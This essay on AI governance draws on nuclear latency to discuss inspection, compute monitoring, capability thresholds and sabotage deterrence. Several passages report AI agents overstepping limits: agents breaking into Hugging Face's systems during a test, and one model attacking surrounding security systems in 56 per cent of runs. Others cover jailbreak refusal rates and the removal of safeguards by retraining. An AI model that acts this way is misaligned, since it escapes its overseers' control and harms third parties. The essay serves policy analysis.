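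Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, disagree with Vaynman and Volpe about distinguishability. They see a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes, and describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. Their description fits a country that runs power reactors on imported fuel, but not Japan, which reprocesses fuel for its energy policy, or the many countries that enrich uranium for reactors. Latent proliferation arises at these enrichment and reprocessing plants, where Vaynman and Volpe are right that civil and military uses are hard to tell apart.

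### Biological research and AI computing

Biological research is harder to inspect than nuclear plants. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter, for example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building it is in may contain valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe date biotechnology's move into the dead zone to 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began to spread it through the economy. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but still has no standing verification system. Negotiators tried to add one and failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrecy, research on defences, and export controls.

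A country with an advanced vaccine industry could have much of what it needs for a biological weapon without ever having wanted one. Biology may be a closer parallel to AI than uranium is, because the relevant skills are spread across a large civilian industry and there is no single scarce material to count.

Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone, in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Civilian and military AI systems can be almost identical, and an inspector would have to examine software that companies and armed forces both want to keep secret. This placement is a prediction from their theory, because their 2023 study covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies that merely improve them.

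Daley is less pessimistic because he looks at the computers instead of the software. Developers train the most advanced models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which need conspicuous buildings, power and cooling. He thinks this makes computing harder to monitor than missiles in silos, which satellites can count, but easier to monitor than biotechnology. But the same cluster may serve customers, scientists and spies, so finding it may not reveal what it is used for.

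| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it in use? | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easily | Narrowly | Satellites can do much of the checking |
| Nuclear fuel plants | With difficulty | Narrowly | Inspectors must look closely but learn few other secrets |
| Biological research since 1953 | With difficulty | Widely, mainly in civilian industry | Inspectors must look closely and may learn trade secrets |
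| AI computing clusters | The buildings are visible, but their uses are not | Widely | The amount of computing is easier to check than its purpose |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so a government can give a civilian reason for each step towards a bomb. Inspection was tolerable because nuclear technology is not widely integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to tell apart, but AI is more widely integrated. The worry about approaching a dangerous capability unintentionally therefore carries over to AI more easily than inspection does.

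### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the early years of a powerful technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Latency is not one of the groups, and Hatz does not describe any of the works as arguing that a state or company could approach a dangerous capability without deciding to acquire it. Some may touch on the idea, but it has not been a main reason for comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

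Most of the works assume an actor that knows what it wants. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb project, and concluded that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. Other works are about the failure of the 1946 plan for international ownership, or about whether AI needs an inspectorate like the IAEA.

Two strands of the literature come closer to addressing latency. One is a proposal to control computer chips as governments control fissile material, with restrictions that apply whatever the buyer intends. In the other, on domestic regulation, David Manheim and colleagues want auditors to allow for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that a model's developers did not plan. They draw this lesson from safety regulation rather than the history of proliferation.

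Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid repeating failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a particular nuclear control would work for AI. Many of the writers covered in the review doubt that an AI version of the IAEA would work.

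### Astra and the Critical threshold

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that one of its unreleased models, Astra, might have become dangerously good at hacking. The company has a policy called the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

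- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 18 August it still called the evidence preliminary (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

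Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI ran or commissioned this work itself, so the public cannot independently check much of it.

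The case resembles latent proliferation in some respects. Programmers need to find flaws to fix them, so the civilian and dangerous skills overlap almost completely. OpenAI reported the advance in hacking together with an advance in general programming, and described no decision to build a weapon. It learned what the model could do only by testing it. An engineer can calculate in advance how much uranium a centrifuge plant could enrich, but an AI developer may not know how close a model is to a threshold until the model has passed it.

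But OpenAI was aware of the risk as it approached the threshold. It had listed hacking as a danger since 2023, and in February 2026 it had treated an earlier model as High, the level below Critical. Much like the energy minister who reads the running total and approves the next project anyway, OpenAI kept training more capable models while measuring this risk. It knowingly accepted the chance of acquiring a Critical capability, even if it had not decided to acquire one.

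OpenAI's two fuller posts on Astra do not mention nuclear weapons. Most people who draw nuclear parallels with AI are academics or strategists, and they usually compare chips with uranium, or a race between companies or countries with the Cold War arms race.

### Handing AI research to AI

Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported a different kind of gradual change. In September 2026 it estimated that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures call for caution.

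A laboratory could hand over most of its research to Claude without ever deciding to. Each team gives Claude one more task because it saves time, just as each energy minister approves one more sensible project. Many researchers worry that this could lead to AI improving AI too fast for people to oversee.

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace, however, so the change in who led the work had not yet produced a comparable change in speed. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If the 26 per cent measured working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go

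1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take over at least half the work. Research does not divide so neatly, because cheap help also lets people try more experiments. But as with breakout time and critical time, one part of a process can change quickly while the whole changes much less.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley's reasoning about AI resembles the case for monitoring nuclear capability. He considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing, and neither could carry out such a run unmonitored. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong.

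The agreement would give warning but would not limit what either country could build. Daley thinks both countries might value the warning if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

Timing matters as much for AI training as it does for separated plutonium. A company can copy a trained model quickly, so inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it has finished are too late to intervene. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed beforehand.

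He also expects better monitoring to create new problems. Records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Governments would fear this and restrict what they shared. Opponents of the agreement could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive inspection, which would increase the fear of spying. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspection.

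Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Each side would still have to make a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept.

### Capability thresholds

Thresholds like OpenAI's apply the logic of latency more directly than computing limits do, because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its owner intends. In August, once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security rules.

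The definition still leaves much to judgement. Two competent evaluators could disagree about how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI also wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had reached it, and judged that its own safeguards were good enough for release. It promised to involve government agencies and outside safety groups in testing, but it still had more control over its own assessment than a state under IAEA safeguards, which does not write its own inspection report.

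Klyman and Piliero want governments to require companies to assess advanced models in secure facilities before release. They also favour limits on conduct, such as a promise by the United States and China to restrict the use of AI in influence operations. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Outsiders can check conduct without inspecting every laboratory, but they can respond only after the harm has happened. Governing conduct therefore gives up the main benefit expected from the argument from latency, which is time to act beforehand.

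### Deterrence by sabotage

The most drastic proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper argues that a country trying to build it first might lose control of the system, or might keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten rival states, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. A government that expected this would have less reason to start.

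"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers are already in a standoff in which each is deterred from seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage its AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. To stop such a conflict from spreading, the paper suggests making these stages clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves consumers.

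The name MAIM is somewhat misleading because it echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a country retaliates after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a country attacks because a rival is getting close to a dangerous capability, which more closely resembles the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's enrichment plants. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, and note that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

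They argue that AI projects are easier to stop than this comparison suggests. Building a huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as on the surface, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the American AI industry is already so large and varied that it would be difficult to attack effectively. An industry with many data centres and copies of its models would be much less vulnerable than a single giant project.

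Another danger is preventive war, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among the risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field. Leaders who believe the winner could dominate the world have a reason to attack before a rival wins. Mueller adds that the belief matters even if it is wrong, and advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what its AI could do.

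### Gradual progress and the missing line

A threat of sabotage works best if everyone knows what would provoke it, but gradual progress may provide no clear trigger. A rival watching Anthropic in 2026 would have seen the share of research led by Claude rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and would have had to choose when to object. No particular figure marks the start of a bid for dominance, and Anthropic itself found that its pace had not doubled. Similarly, for more than three weeks OpenAI could not say for certain whether its Astra model had crossed a threshold that the company itself had written, and foreign intelligence services would probably have known less.

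Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe a deliberate attempt to win the AI race, such as a government project in the desert with thousands of chips. For smaller or less obvious cases, their rule is that a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project is too risky. In practice, the most nervous government sets the limit, and a company that is only improving its products may not know what it is.

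Sarah Kreps comes close to this objection in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do and what they want. She proposes a faster and more open race to shorten that period. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that racing already leads companies to neglect safety. A faster race would also give governments less time to agree on a line.

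Defenders of MAIM can answer that a rival could match its sabotage to the size of the advance, slowing a training run slightly after a small advance and saving stronger measures for a larger one. This approach suits gradual progress better than a single strike does. The rival could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that would make progress easier to judge.

Secrecy is a problem for the first answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think it helps that training runs often go wrong by themselves, because this hides sabotage. But a developer who blames a bug will not learn that a rival objects, so the attack may delay the project without deterring the next one. The second answer is better, but it again raises the problem of what inspectors should look for.

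### Decisions to train and release

Training a leading model such as OpenAI's Astra takes chips, electricity, staff and money, so a developer cannot acquire one without approving its training. OpenAI made several decisions about training and access in 2026. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. It held back some larger runs for longer, restarted the biggest on 28 August, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

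Someone approves each AI training run, just as someone approves every reactor and fuel plant. In either case, the approval may be for a purpose other than acquiring the dangerous capability. A company may approve a training run to make a better programming assistant and discover only later that the assistant is also very good at hacking.

Release is a clearer decision point than training, because by then the company has tested the model and can know roughly what it does. A regulator who wanted one identifiable moment to intervene could choose release. But some harm may come before release. The Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, happened during a test, so a government that supervised only releases would have missed it.

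### No separate work on a weapon

A state with plutonium still has to build a device, and someone usually has to authorise that work. Once an AI model can find and exploit a flaw, no comparable step remains, and a person with unrestricted access can use it to attack almost as soon as they decide to. In this respect, AI is a better example than nuclear technology of approaching a capability without a decision to acquire it.

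The safeguards that developers add are the main remaining obstacle. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also screens requests and monitors accounts, so the remaining 8.5 per cent does not measure how often an attacker would succeed. But these protections depend on the company keeping control of the model. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone who can retrain a model can remove common safeguards easily and cheaply.

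A model might help someone design a dangerous organism for use as a biological weapon, but that person would still have to make it and spread it. As with nuclear weapons, there is more practical work between the knowledge and the weapon, and more chance that someone will notice.

An AI system may also act without a human decision, because an agent can choose its own way of completing a task. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent problem to measure, since a stock of plutonium does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI set up a test with extremely difficult hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra was the more capable model, so greater capability does not always mean greater danger of this kind.

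The long restraint of many latent nuclear states is weak evidence that AI companies will show similar restraint, because companies deploy their models right away and earn money by letting people use them. A company can still restrict a model's most dangerous functions, as OpenAI did, but it has a commercial reason to loosen those restrictions later.

### Companies in the lead

According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A government could therefore gain access to a powerful capability because firms on its territory had developed it for their customers. That government would be closer to acquiring a capability without deciding to than India or France was, because public officials ran those countries' nuclear programmes. However, the firms' managers would still have made decisions, and the government could have chosen whether to regulate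 the firms.

Rivals may find it hard to tell a company's product from a national programme. Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to remain fairly visible because companies want to sell them, but warn that governments could use this open commercial activity to conceal military work. They propose that leading states and companies form "AI cartels" to agree on standards for military systems, such as distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets.

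The proposal to mark military systems rightly assumes that distinguishability can change. In the early 1960s American and Soviet space rockets looked much like long-range missiles. Later the missiles went into silos and the space rockets grew larger, so the two became easy to tell apart. But marking military systems would not help much with a civilian model that can already hack, because the model would carry no military label and an army could use it anyway.

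### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", by recording where they are and stopping smugglers from supplying terrorists and other rogue buyers. The comparison has some basis, because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. A country without enough chips would struggle to train a leading model, just as a state without fissile material cannot build a bomb.

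The separative work needed to produce a bomb's worth of uranium is fixed by physics, while developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a particular capability halves every year. If a training run only just reached the legal threshold when an agreement began, three years later a developer could produce the same capability with an eighth of the computing and would not have to declare it. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more ordinary projects.

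Some models also improve when they use more computing power to work through a problem after training, and a limit on training would not cover that improvement. Daley accepts this and defends such limits only as a useful near-term warning sign. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

The products differ even more. A stock of plutonium is enough for only a limited number of bombs, whereas a thief could copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, any number of times. Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material, which would not detect this theft because copying the weights removes nothing. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.
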